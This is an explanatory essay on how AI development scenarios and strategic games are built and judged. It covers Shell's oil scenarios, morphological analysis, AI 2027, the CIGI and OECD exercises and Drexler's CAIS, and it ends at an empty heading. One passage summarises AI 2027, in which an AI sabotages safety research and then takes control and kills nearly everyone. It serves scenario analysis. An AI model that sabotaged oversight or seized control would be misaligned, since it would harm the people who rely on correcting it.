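# AI scenarios and strategic games: how they treat alternative paths, and how well they predict

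## What is a scenario, and how does it differ from a forecast?

Scenario analysis means describing several ways events could unfold, so that people can think each one through in advance. US military analysts developed it in the 1950s, companies such as the oil firm Royal Dutch Shell took it up around 1970, and researchers now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI). In a related practice, the strategic game, people play the roles of governments and AI companies, and their choices determine what happens.

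People use scenarios and strategic games when they doubt that anyone can predict the future well enough to plan for a single version of it. That doubt is reasonable for AI. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI strategy, notes that forecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often similar things have happened before. For many questions about advanced AI, it is unclear what would count as similar.

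### The basic terms

A *scenario* describes a course of events that could happen, though not necessarily the most likely one, to help people think or plan. Suppose a writer in 2026 describes the following events. In 2028 an American company trains an AI system that writes software better than the company's best engineers but is poor at judging which research questions deserve effort. The company runs thousands of copies, and its research speeds up. A foreign intelligence service steals the system. The US government asks the company to stop training stronger systems until it can guard them, the company refuses, and the two countries begin to race.

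A *forecast* is a claim about what will happen, with a stated or implied probability, that someone can later score. "There is a 15% chance that a foreign state steals a leading AI company's best system before the end of 2028" is a forecast about one event in the story. One such forecast proves little about a forecaster's accuracy, but with many, a scorer can check whether events given a 15% chance happened about 15% of the time. Forecasts of quantities are even easier to check. Pierre Wack's *Scenarios* (1985) cites five prominent forecasters whose median prediction in mid-1981 was that the US economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, when it actually shrank by 1.8%.

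The AI system in the story has a particular *capability mix*, meaning the set of its abilities and how strong each one is. It is excellent at programming but poor at choosing research questions, so the company still needs its senior researchers. The plot depends on this need, which a single overall level ("as good as a strong engineer") would not show.

The company's refusal is a *branch point*, a moment when a different choice or event would have changed the course of the story. In a *strategic game*, players make the choices at branch points. One player would act for the company and others for the two governments, while a *facilitator* would run the game and decide what their actions lead to. If the company's player agreed to stop, the game would depart from the written story. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws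 on 43 sessions of one such game, Intelligence Rising.

If everything in the story has happened by 2030, someone looking back might say "there would have been no race if the company had stopped." This is a *counterfactual*, a claim about what would have happened if some past event had been different. Before the event, the same possibility was a branch in a scenario.

Not everyone uses the word "scenario" this way. Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*, recounts that the first scenario writers meant a sequence of events, while later corporate planners meant a future state of the world, however it came about. Convergence Analysis allows a third usage, in which a scenario is a combination of settings, such as "advanced AI in about five years" plus "safety turns out to be hard". Hughes reviews classifications of scenarios and finds that most still require a sequence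 of events. The difference matters for alternative paths because a description of an end state contains no branch points.

### Herman Kahn and the use of improbable stories

The idea of a scenario as a sequence of events comes from Herman Kahn, who worked in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. Kahn studied nuclear war between the superpowers, which had never happened, so there were no past cases to examine. He wrote out different paths into such a war and, according to Millett, persuaded the Air Force that different sequences of events could lead to very different outcomes, some much worse than others.

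He defended the method in Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios*, a text that Toffler (1972), in *The Futurists*, credits to Kahn and Anthony Wiener's 1967 book *The Year 2000*. A scenario there is a "hypothetical sequence of events" that could plausibly lead to some situation. It helps an analyst find the branching points that depend on critical choices, and it forces him to work out details that he could skip in an abstract discussion. Scenarios can also serve as artificial case histories where real ones are scarce. Kahn and Wiener extended the method to the past as well, to other ways in which crises such as Suez or Berlin might have ended. They were explicit that a scenario is not a predictive device. (The book also contained forecasts of technology, which Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, went back and assessed.)

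Any detailed scenario is improbable because every step in it has to happen. If the 2028 story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of happening. Adding details to make the story more vivid lowers that chance further.

An unlikely scenario can still be worth writing. A company that puts the chance of theft at 5% has reason to plan for it if the theft would be ruinous. The planning can also help in situations that no scenario described, because defences that keep out a foreign intelligence service will hinder a criminal gang or an angry employee too. Kahn and Wiener add that real history often looks implausible, even in retrospect, and that a planner who sticks to the most probable developments will keep being surprised.

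But a story that its author never called likely is very hard to refute. If the theft happens, readers will credit the writer with foresight, and if it doesn't, the writer can truthfully say it was only a possibility. Six stories with six endings are even harder to refute, since one of them will probably resemble what happens. A critic can still show that some step in a scenario could not have occurred, or wait and show that the real outcome fell outside the whole set.

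Attaching probabilities would remove much of this protection, and scenario planners have argued for decades about whether to do so. Those who refuse say that probabilities look more precise than they are, and that managers who see one scenario marked "most likely" will stop preparing for the rest. They also report that a team can usually agree on which scenarios are plausible but rarely on how probable each one is. Millett, who had worked on more than 100 scenario projects and sold a method that does use probabilities, replies that people never treat scenarios equally anyway. They favour the ones they find interesting or would like to see, and having to state a probability makes them explain why.

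Shell's experience supports him on the first point. *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013) reports that when the company's planners offered three scenarios, managers were tempted to take the middle one as a best guess, and that from 1989 the planners normally offered two. Probabilities also tend to come back for a practical reason. As Convergence Analysis notes, few strategies work in every scenario, so someone eventually has to decide which scenarios to take more seriously.

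### Shell before the 1973 oil crisis

Scenario planning owes most of its reputation to its use at Shell. From 1965 Shell planned its business with a system that looked six years ahead and, in Wack's account, assumed the future would be more of the same. Wack moved from Shell's French company to the central planning group in 1971 and worked with Ted Newland, who had already started writing alternative futures for oil. Their first scenarios, produced that year, covered a reasonable range of outcomes but got no response from Shell's top managers, who could see no way to use them.

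For the second set, which they presented in September 1972, the planners studied what each oil-producing country would want. Saudi Arabia, for instance, would soon earn more than it could usefully spend, so it had good reason to leave oil in the ground. Three of the six scenarios therefore described a break in supply, which the planners timed for 1975, when a price agreement came up for renegotiation. The other three assumed there would somehow be enough oil.

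One of those three, which the planners called the "three-miracles" scenario, shows how an improbable scenario can be useful. Oil companies would have to find very large reserves in every promising region at once, though Shell's exploration staff gave each region a 30% chance. For three regions with independent finds, the combined chance would be less than 3%. The producing countries would have to pump as much as consumers wanted and leave the proceeds in banks, where inflation would erode their value. And no war, accident or jump in demand could occur, because there would be no spare capacity to cover it. Wack's team did not believe any of this. They wrote it to show managers what the company's ordinary growth plans assumed, and Wack says that this half of the set is what won top management's attention.

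In October 1973 Arab producers imposed an embargo, and oil prices quadrupled. In its own history of the scenarios, Shell (2013) says its decision makers were mentally prepared because they had already imagined such a crisis. The business magazine strategy+business credits the scenario team with early warning of the 1979 price shock, the 1986 price collapse and the fall of the Soviet Union as well. In writing about AI, Gruetzemacher and colleagues repeat the claim that scenario planning helped Shell significantly outperform other oil companies during the crisis.

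The evidence for that is thin. Wack concedes that after the 1972 presentations no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres really acted on them. He thinks the 1973 versions did much better, but he also says the embargo converted any manager who still doubted, so the effect of the scenarios is hard to separate from that of the crisis.

In *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*, Michael Jefferson (2022) went back to Shell's planning books. He joined Shell as chief economist in January 1974, after the oil shock, but the books are dated, so he could check what the planners had written before it. The highest price in any scenario in the January 1973 volume was $6.15 a barrel, while Jefferson had earlier given Shell's chairman a private guess of $10 to $12. He also found the team's most famous image, of a company about to enter "the rapids", in a book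 from October 1974, a year after the embargo, whereas Wack dates it to 1973, before the embargo. The scenarios also contributed to a costly investment. The higher oil prices in the 1971 set favoured coal and nuclear power, and in 1973 Shell bought half of a reactor company, Gulf General Atomics. It gave up its share in 1981, having concluded that nobody could build the reactor profitably.

Shell was not alone in seeing trouble ahead. Andersson (2021), in *Ghost in a Shell*, mentions a study in which BP, a rival company, foresaw that producers would restrict supply. She describes the later Shell legend as a "mythologization" that followed Wack's 1985 articles. Turnbull (2022), in *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’*, finds that other oil companies also warned governments of shortages. Madureira is kinder to Wack and Newland, but gives James Akins, a US State Department official, equal credit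 for guessing what was coming.

Wilkinson and Kupers, both formerly of Shell, interviewed almost every surviving veteran of the scenario work and found "no solid examples" of Shell anticipating developments better than other companies. Turnbull disagrees with the strongest doubters. He concludes from Wack's papers that the scenarios influenced the company, and he finds signs in British archives that they also influenced the government's response to the crisis. Such influence seems likely, but nobody has shown that the scenarios gave Shell an advantage over its competitors.

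### Three kinds of path not taken

Shell's planners wanted managers to consider more than one future. The sociologist Daniel Bell, who chaired an American commission on long-range problems, gave a reason for this besides the risk of guessing wrong. In *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), he warned that preoccupation with one picture of the future may close off other paths that society might have preferred. A *path not taken* is a course of development that was once open but was abandoned, lost out or was never tried. Each of these three cases requires different evidence.

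In the 1980s many companies built expert systems, programs that applied rules written down by human specialists, but systems that learn from data have since replaced them in most uses. Historians can study what the supporters of a losing approach spent, published and achieved, though already knowing the outcome makes this harder.

People may also be passing over an option now. The company in the 2028 story could have built several narrow tools, such as a bug finder and a proof checker, instead of a single system that does most of an engineer's work. Nobody knows yet how that would turn out, and there are no records to consult, but someone can still try it.

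Finally, events may have already departed from an earlier scenario. In "Carter Miracle", one of Shell's 1977 scenarios, President Jimmy Carter's moral leadership restored confidence and international trade revived, but Carter lost the next election. Because the text of an old scenario is fixed, a reader can find exactly where events departed from it and ask whether the writer misunderstood how the world works or whether one uncertain event went the other way.

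Confusing these situations leads to bad inferences, such as concluding that a technology failed because a scenario about it is outdated, or that an approach would fail with today's computers because it failed in 1990.

A *winners' narrative* is an account of the past that treats the winning approach as inevitable. People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, and this hindsight bias makes such accounts easy to believe.

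After their 43 sessions, Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that AI is not bound to a predetermined path. That may well be true, but a game in which players steer the technology is weak evidence for it, because the designers gave players those choices.

### Two standards of success

One way to judge a scenario or a game is to compare it with what happened. A forecast can be scored, while a set of scenarios can be checked for whether events fell within its range and whether the causes it described were the real ones. Shell's 1972 scenarios did fairly well on causes, since oil-producing countries did restrict supply, but they put the disruption about two years too late, and the highest price in the planning book that followed was far too low.

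The other way to judge a scenario exercise is to ask whether it improved decisions. Hughes describes a school of planners who value what people learn during the exercise more than the reliability of the finished scenarios. Wilkinson and Kupers answer "yes" for Shell's narrower scenarios, such as those about a single project or country, and "only indirectly" for its global ones. The question is hard to answer because what the same people would have decided without the exercise can't be observed.

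An exercise can be useful without being accurate, or the reverse. If the company in the 2028 story reads it in time and guards its system well enough to prevent the theft, the scenario will have been wrong about events but very useful. Shell's 1972 scenarios of a supply crisis came much closer to what happened, but most of the company's decision centres did not act on them.

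## How are scenarios of AI development built?

Writers of AI scenarios mostly combine the possible outcomes of two uncertainties, combine a longer list of factors, or describe a single path in detail. Whichever method they use, they leave out nearly every future they could describe. Shell's planners, for example, presented six scenarios in 1972 but could have written hundreds. The choice of method determines much of what is left out.

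### Crossing two uncertainties

The simplest method starts with a list of things that nobody can predict and that would matter a great deal. The team picks the two it thinks matter most and draws them as the axes of a square, with an extreme value at each end. Each corner then becomes the setting for a story.

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, presented its 2025 scenarios in nearly this form. In the web edition, *The future of AI*, one axis is speed. At one end, AI systems take over much of AI research and progress accelerates. At the other, progress levels off and companies build narrower products. The second axis is concentration, which ranges from one dominant developer to many competing ones. The resulting square contains five scenarios. In "Plateau", AI companies run out of good training data. In "Big AI", a few American companies come to control the technology.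 The other three cover diplomacy after a serious AI incident, an arms race between the United States and China, and a rapid takeoff in which AI improves itself.

Each scenario splits into two endings. "Plateau" splits in 2027, when the fictional company FrontierAI bets on one last enormous training run. In the ending "A Bright Winter", the run brings only modest gains, investors leave, and cheap models spread quietly through daily life. In "Decentralised Mayhem", the run succeeds. A rival then publishes a comparable model for anyone to download, outsiders break its safeguards by December 2027, and a wave of automated hacking follows.

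Neither axis covers whether those safeguards will hold, yet the second ending depends on it. Any two-axis scheme has this problem, because the team discards most alternatives when it chooses the axes and leaves every other uncertainty for the writer to fill in as background. Nine candidate uncertainties give 36 possible pairs of axes, and a reader who sees the scenarios from one pair can't tell what the other 35 would have produced.

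The Centre's team acknowledges this in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), saying that the two dimensions are "not precisely defined" and that the position of each scenario is approximate. The square is there to help readers navigate the scenarios. The team built them using a different method, chosen because it could handle more than two dimensions.

### Combining many factors

That method is called *morphological analysis*. The team lists the factors that matter, gives each one a few possible values, and treats every combination of values as a candidate scenario. The example below has four factors with three values each.

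| Factor | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress | stalls | steady | accelerates |
| Leading developers | one far ahead | two close rivals | many at the same level |
| Access to the best systems | secret | sold as a service | free to download |
| Government limits | none | national rules | international treaty |

The box gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations, too many to think through one at a time. So the team looks for pairs of values that could not occur together. Four factors form six pairs, and each pair of factors has nine pairs of values, so the team has 54 judgements to make.

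Suppose the team rules out combinations that pair "one far ahead" with "free to download", because rivals could download the leader's system. That removes nine combinations. It then rules out "stalls" with "one far ahead", because the others would catch up. It also rules out "free to download" with "international treaty", because a treaty that limits the strongest systems would be unlikely to let everyone have them. Each of these two rules also covers nine combinations, but the first rule already removed three of them, so each removes six more, leaving 60.

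The first pair is close to a contradiction. Ruling out the second is a guess about business that could be wrong, because a company that owned most of the world's AI chips might keep its lead for years. An analyst who disagrees can restore the six combinations if the team has published a list of the pairs it ruled out.

The Centre for Future Generations published its reasons for choosing the factors in its scenarios. It says it began with 25 factors, although its lists contain only 22, and kept nine. It dropped factors that mostly act through the others, such as a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, and factors that mostly follow from them, such as mass unemployment. It then turned each of the nine into a yes-or-no question with a threshold. For example, the answer for "powerful open-weight models" is yes if anyone can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ computing operations. The nine questions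 have 512 possible combinations of answers.

The team describes four kinds of combination that it removed or set aside:

- A clear front-runner alongside a narrow American lead over China, with no international agreement. The team considered these incompatible.
- Unsolved alignment (the problem of making AI systems share their developers' goals) without automated AI research. The team thought alignment would matter less if systems stayed weaker.
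- A US–China arms race without automated AI research, which the team called unrealistic.
- Powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse.

The arms-race rule alone removes a quarter of all combinations, and it is open to doubt because governments can race for something they only expect. The last rule, which excludes harmless open models, is stranger. The team says it left them out "not because it is unlikely" that they will exist, but because misuse is more relevant to policy and the set had to stay small. That choice is defensible for an exercise in preparing for trouble. But a policymaker who reads only the stories will find powerful open models only where someone misuses them, and could easily mistake this for a finding.

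Even if the team applied all four rules strictly, 210 combinations would remain. Through internal discussion, the team grouped the remaining combinations into ten narratives, asking whether changing one factor would alter what a decision-maker should do. This step reduced the set much more sharply than the rules did, and it is harder to inspect. The team gives one example, the US–China rivalry, and acknowledges that some nuanced variations were lost.

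The team then wrote each narrative year by year. When two narratives began alike, the team used the same text for both until an event separated them, so the branch points are easy to find. The first draft assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict, but some outside experts who reviewed it thought a long standoff was also possible, so "Arms Race" now has an ending for each. The team considered giving the scenarios probabilities but decided against it.

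### Letting a survey group the combinations

Building scenarios through discussion becomes impractical with more factors. *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) lists 14 factors with three or four values each, which gives 15,116,544 combinations. The researchers, from the US National Intelligence University, used a survey and a clustering program to reduce these to four scenarios.

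The survey invited AI researchers, safety specialists and risk analysts, and also recruited through online forums on AI alignment. Respondents rated the likelihood and impact of each value separately. There were 79 sets of likelihood ratings but only 42 for impact, which many people found hard to judge. A very fast jump in AI capability got the highest impact rating, 88 out of 100, but only 45 for likelihood. Respondents gave a likelihood rating of 66 to advanced AI arriving in 20 to 40 years, 42 to its arriving sooner and 43 to its arriving later. The paper gives some of these figures as percentages, but the three timing ratings add up to 151, so they can't be probabilities.

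The authors took pairs of values, averaged the two ratings in each pair, and used an algorithm to sort 1,120 pairs, rather than complete futures, into groups with similar scores. They set the number of groups at four, and from these they wrote "Balancing Act", with slow progress in a world of inward-looking countries; "Accelerating Change", in which large companies gain power over states; "Shadow Intelligent Networks", where many limited systems become capable by working together; and "Emergence", with a sudden leap during an arms race.

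Averaging two ratings doesn't test whether the two values are compatible. If respondents think both are likely, the pair scores high even if one rules out the other. The study included a check for inconsistent pairs, but the example it gives is a value matched with itself. The 47 values it counts can form only 1,081 different pairs, fewer than the 1,120 it kept, so it is also unclear what the check removed.

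Sorting by score also tends to group mild values with mild ones and severe values with severe ones, so a future with slow progress and a fierce arms race has no obvious place among the four scenarios. Kilian and colleagues publish the average rating for every value, which would let someone else group the values differently. But they give no reason for leaving out any particular combination, since the algorithm didn't require one.

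### The case for scenario planning, and some objections

In its case for AI scenario planning, Convergence Analysis argues that forecasts alone are too weak a basis for AI policy, because experts disagree widely and their answers change with the wording of a question. In a 2019 tournament on AI progress, forecasters on the website Metaculus only narrowly beat chance. Mühlbacher and Scoblic analysed the site's forecasts on a different set of AI questions and thought it did better than that. Its error score on the yes-or-no questions was 0.207, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time and zero for perfect forecasts. In a later tournament on existential risks, AI specialists and superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) argued for months without converging on the risk from AI.

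The group therefore wants people to test strategies in several scenarios and use the results to decide which questions most need a forecast. It also argues for studying factors in combination. An earlier arrival of advanced AI might be better than a later one if the AI turned out to be easy to control and its benefits were large, even though a longer wait may look safer when timing is considered alone. Analysts miss such interactions when they consider factors one at a time, as Hua and Belfield did in a study of EU competition law whose factors allowed 486 combinations.

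Some readers thought Convergence Analysis had made forecasting look worse than it is. One cited a superforecaster in the existential-risk tournament who noticed no participants with substantial expertise in machine learning. If that is right, the participants' failure to converge may reflect who was invited more than whether anyone can predict AI. The reader suggested that extrapolating spending, hardware prices and known trends in training would have been a stronger baseline.

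The same reader also disputed the group's verdict that the Kilian scenarios can be no more reliable than the expert forecasts behind them. The reader argued that experts might disagree about when advanced AI will arrive but agree about what would follow from an early arrival, and that scenarios could capture that agreement. The essay's author accepted this in principle but doubted that experts would agree on enough, since 14 factors have 91 pairwise relationships. The argument is a good defence of scenarios in general but a weak defence of this survey, which asked about each value separately and so collected no direct judgements about how one value would affect another.

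### Writing one path in detail

Some writers don't use a grid. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in 2025, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, almost month by month. In early 2027 its AI systems come close to automating programming, and China steals one of them. The systems then speed up their own development until they surpass people at every kind of mental work. Researchers notice signs that the newest system is sabotaging safety research, and a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down. If it votes to continue, AI systems gradually take control and kill nearly everyone in 2030. If it votes to slow down, the company prevents this by switching to a safer design.

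Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the project. The team wrote the period up to mid-2025, then worked out what would follow, and repeated this step until it reached an ending. It then discarded the draft and went through the process again. The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and on comments from more than 100 people. It reached the catastrophe without having set out to reach any particular ending.

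*AI 2027* also has a hopeful ending, which its team wrote after the first by working backwards from the outcome they wanted. In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explains that they wanted to see what success would look like and where it would diverge from failure. They also worried that a single ending would make them seem more certain than they were. The hopeful ending shows what they thought success would require, so it is a different kind of evidence from the first, which they wrote forwards.

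Lifland recalls that he and his co-authors spent some time trying to write a good ending that would still work if two or three months were not enough to solve alignment, but abandoned those drafts because each needed geopolitical assumptions they couldn't believe. In the published version, humanity gets lucky, and the developers never have enough time to be confident that their systems are safe. The failure to write a safer path is informative, but it may reflect the situation the writers had already put their characters in, with China only months behind.

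Lifland says the aim was to make the story as plausible as possible for its level of detail. A vague story is more likely to come true, but it gives critics less to disagree with and planners less to work on. On the biggest questions, such as whether the AI would be misaligned and how governments would get involved, the authors wrote what they thought most likely. For details, they often had to choose something improbable. For example, they gave the AI one specific set of goals, which Lifland recalls giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance.

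Choosing the most likely event at every step would not have solved the problem, because the resulting story would be too calm. Lifland imagines a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. A writer who always picks the more likely option will leave it out every month, but over three years the chance of at least one such event is about 67%. Lifland suspects that *AI 2027* still has too few surprises, although adding more would have given critics more unlikely details to attack.

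Long stories are also hard to revise. The team could adjust its figures for computing power late in the process, but moving the takeoff to 2028 or 2029 would have meant rewriting much of the text. Kokotajlo's median date was about 2027 when the work began and had moved later by publication, but the takeoff stayed in 2027. The AI Futures Project has since added a note that 2027 was its most likely single year and that its authors' medians were somewhat later.

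Writers using this method discard alternatives in almost every paragraph, usually without recording them. The AI Futures Project does better than most. In its supporting research, it considers several hypotheses about what goals an AI might have, and it notes in the story that progress from research engineer to superhuman AI could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower. But the story shows only one speed. Readers of *AI 2027* have to invent the missing branch themselves, whereas an empty cell in a morphological box is easy to spot. The project invited people to write alternatives and offered prizes for the best ones.

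Good prose makes it even harder to keep other possibilities in mind. Scott Alexander, a popular blogger, rewrote the drafts of *AI 2027* to make them more engaging. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) warns that what entertains an audience may not be a useful guide to the future. He was writing about novels and films. *AI 2027* has far more research behind it than most of those, but it faced some of the same pressure to entertain. Inference Magazine's review of *AI 2027* recommends reading it both as a step-by-step forecast and as speculative fiction meant to convince.

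### Exercises with governments

Governments have used the grid methods, perhaps because they need to defend their choice of scenarios. According to the Centre for Future Generations, the UK government built its scenarios for AI in 2030 with morphological analysis, and Norway has used the method to plan its security policy.

In March 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, brought about 30 people to Ottawa for a one-day scenario exercise. They included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the industry. According to Cass-Beggs and da Mota's *AI National Security Scenarios*, the organisers chose five scenarios from the 30 possible combinations of five levels of AI progress, two levels of human control and three arrangements of leading developers.

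| AI in 2030 | What the organisers did with it |
|---|---|
| Barely better than in 2025 | One scenario, with controllable AI |
| Better, but progress has slowed | Treated as similar to the next row |
| Much better and still improving | One scenario, with controllable AI |
| Roughly equal to people at most mental work | Left out |
| Far beyond people | Three scenarios: several controllable systems, a single controllable one, or uncontrollable AI |

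The report prints the full grid, with question marks in the combinations without a scenario, and explains each choice. The organisers preferred extreme futures because governments tend to neglect them. They included controllable superintelligence, even though they thought it highly unlikely, because some companies and policymakers are aiming for it. Three of the five scenarios therefore feature superintelligence by 2030. This proportion reflects which futures the organisers wanted officials to consider and is not an estimate that superintelligence has a 60% chance of arriving by then.

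Their most questionable choice was to cut the fourth row, human-level AI. They expected superintelligence to follow almost at once, when developers run many fast copies of the same system. They may be right, but this is one of the main disputes about AI, and Kilian and colleagues found that their respondents rated a very fast takeoff as less likely than a moderate one. A government that relied on the five scenarios would have no plan for a decade in which AI is about as capable as people. An official can at least see this gap in the grid.

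Comparing several sets of scenarios may not reveal such gaps, because the sets are less independent than they look. The Centre for Future Generations consulted outside experts including Kokotajlo and Lifland of *AI 2027*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota of CIGI, and people from Convergence Analysis. It also used estimates from *AI 2027* as an upper bound on the computing power in its own scenarios. These groups may well be right when they agree that AI will speed up AI research, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among teams that had no contact with each other. They could all have missed the same possibility for the same reason.

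## How do scenarios handle AI that is strong in some abilities and weak in others?

Most scenario writers describe AI capabilities on a single scale. The organisers of the Ottawa exercise used five levels for AI in 2030, from barely better than in 2025 to far beyond people. The five scenarios in *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science), fall into three groups, according to whether progress in AI capabilities has slowed, continued or taken off. A single scale is easy to understand, but it works badly when AI systems are strong in some abilities and weak in others.

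### Two systems with the same average

Suppose someone scores two AI systems out of 100 on five abilities.

| Ability | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 90 | 60 |
| Mathematics | 90 | 60 |
| Writing | 60 | 60 |
| Learning on the job | 30 | 60 |
| Handling physical objects | 30 | 60 |
| **Average** | **60** | **60** |

Suppose also that a system becomes dangerous when its programming score reaches 80, because it can then find and exploit flaws in the software that runs a power grid. System A is past that threshold, and System B is well short of it. The job of an engineer who maintains factory machines, however, requires a score of at least 50 on every ability. System B can do this job, but System A can't because it would neither learn how a particular factory runs nor manage the repairs.

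A government that expects System A should spend money on protecting its power grid, while one that expects System B should think about what will happen to engineers. Neither government could work out what to do from a scenario that only put AI "at level 60".

The average is also a poor guide to the effects of further improvement. If developers raise System A's two lowest scores from 30 to 50, its average rises only to 68, but it can now do the engineer's job and is still dangerous. System B could reach the same average by improving to 68 on everything, without crossing any new threshold.

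Designers can avoid this problem by tracking abilities separately. The strategic game Intelligence Rising does so with a technology tree, a map of which technologies players must develop before others. Among written scenarios, the most systematic attempt comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

### The OECD's nine abilities

In 2025 the OECD published trial versions of nine indicators that compare AI with people. Each indicator has five levels. Level 1 covers things AI has done easily for years, and level 5 covers everything the human ability involves. To reach a level, a system has to show most of what that level describes, and OECD guidance says it must do so consistently and reliably. The best AI of November 2024 was at level 2 or 3 on all nine indicators.

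Those ratings cover the leading systems of every type, including language models, robots and older programs that follow hand-written rules, so the nine scores may come from different systems. If AI scores 3 for both language and vision, someone might still have to connect two systems to get both abilities at once.

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) uses the indicators to describe four scenarios for the OECD. It draws on information up to October 2025, assigns no probabilities, and gives hypothetical scores.

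| Ability | Progress stalls (same as late 2024) | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Judging its own reasoning | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Handling objects | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
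| Acting as a robot in natural surroundings | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The four scenarios lie on a single scale from slow to fast, because no ability has a lower score in a faster scenario. This follows from the team's assumption that the abilities would keep improving at roughly their current relative rates. The historical comparisons also concern one quantity each: the speed of airliners, the discovery of antibiotics, the power of computer chips and the cost of reading DNA.

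The eight variants that accompany the scenarios have different mixes of capabilities. Two of them, "AI as a Narrow Tool" and "Simple AI Agents", are a published counterpart to Systems A and B, because each variant's nine scores add up to 23. The narrow tool is better at solving problems in areas such as coding and mathematics, but it can't string tasks together to reach a larger goal. The simple agent is no better at hard problems, but it keeps better track of its own progress, so it can carry out simple computer work alone.

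"Forgetful AI" and "Digital-Only AI" also have the same total, 30. Forgetful AI can guide robots through some changing real-world environments but fails at tasks that require it to retain what it learns after training. Digital-Only AI has better memory and problem-solving skills but is of little use away from a computer. A warehouse would gain more from Forgetful AI, and a law firm would gain more from Digital-Only AI.

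The variants still include only small differences between abilities. Those attached to the three slower scenarios never move an ability more than one level, and no profile in the set has a gap of more than two levels between its best and worst ability. So the set leaves out a system that equals people at solving problems (level 5) but is no better than today's at judging its own work (level 2), though such a system could be both useful and dangerous.

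Individual indicators also average different abilities. "Knowledge, learning and memory" combines storing and retrieving facts, which language models do very well, with learning from new experience, which they largely couldn't do when the OECD rated them. The combined rating of 3 doesn't describe either ability very well.

AI looks much more uneven on another measure from Hobbs and colleagues. For each scenario, they estimate the longest task an AI system could finish at least half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. For "Progress Stalls", they doubled the task lengths that AI could already manage, which gave a day for scientific questions, four hours for programming and four minutes for navigating websites. A planner could do more with these figures than with a rating of 2 for problem solving, because they come closer to describing a job.

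The OECD has since started comparing AI's abilities with those that jobs require. According to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, the OECD's new index covers all nine areas. The OECD (2026) found that some occupations are most exposed to systems that handle language and reasoning, and others to robots and machine vision. Scenario writers who want to cover employment will therefore need a profile of AI's abilities, because a faster or slower version of the same AI would not show which workers it is likely to affect.

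Hobbs and colleagues interviewed nine specialists, who expected faster progress in mathematics and programming than in robotics or open-ended social tasks. The specialists were unsure whether general-purpose systems would dominate or specialised ones would prove more effective. Several writers have described futures without a single *general agent*, meaning one artificial system that can do most kinds of task and pursue long-term goals on its own.

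### Comprehensive AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that AI could eventually do nearly every task better than people without anyone building a general agent. He expected a growing collection of *AI services*, each doing a bounded task. In his example, a superb translator would need to know a great deal about history, psychology and chemistry, but it would use this knowledge only to turn one text into another, and then stop.

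The collection becomes comprehensive because some of the services develop new services. If nobody offers what a customer needs, these services work out what the customer wants, build something, test it and improve it after complaints. Drexler uses the same reasoning to explain how AI progress could speed up. AI can gradually automate human tasks, including the ones that make up AI research. This speedup would happen across many tools and laboratories, without any single program having to rewrite itself.

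Drexler gave several reasons to expect this path. In 2019 companies already sold most AI as services, such as speech recognition and search. A translation program doesn't need to be able to train new AI. Developers who train systems centrally can pool experience from a fleet of self-driving cars, which may cover millions of miles a day, and can test a fixed product before releasing it. He also argued that anyone able to build a self-improving agent could more easily use similar techniques to build services that do the same work.

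The main objection is that competition would favour general agents anyway. Customers who use separate services have to choose them, connect them and check the results, which an agent could do for them. Bounded services also offer no equivalent for someone who wants an AI system to make money by whatever means it can find, with almost no supervision.

Drexler separates tactical decisions from strategic ones. He expects the need for speed to push people to let AI make tactical decisions in markets and on battlefields. Strategic decisions have higher stakes and leave people time to evaluate an AI system's advice, so he thinks people have little incentive to give up control of them. This seems reasonable for a general or a chief executive, but it is less convincing for ordinary office work, where a manager who lets an agent run a project for a week hands over hundreds of small decisions, none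 of them strategic. Drexler accepts that people will want systems that plan and act in the world, and he warns that advanced services could help someone build a dangerous agent.

His expectations about specialisation have held up less well. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years later, objects that he neglected *foundation models*, which developers train on very broad data and then adapt to many purposes. The essay reads Drexler's report as describing companies that train a separate model from scratch for each task, though it allows that he may not have meant this. The translator he describes does have very broad knowledge. But when hundreds of services share one model, a company needs much less extra work to turn that model into a general agent.

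A profile of abilities alone can't represent Drexler's idea, because a bounded service and a general agent could score the same on every ability but differ in what people allow them to do. The experts Hobbs and colleagues consulted similarly say that how much human involvement a system needs is partly a design choice. Scenario writers should therefore specify how much freedom their AI systems have, separately from how able they are.

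### Tool AI

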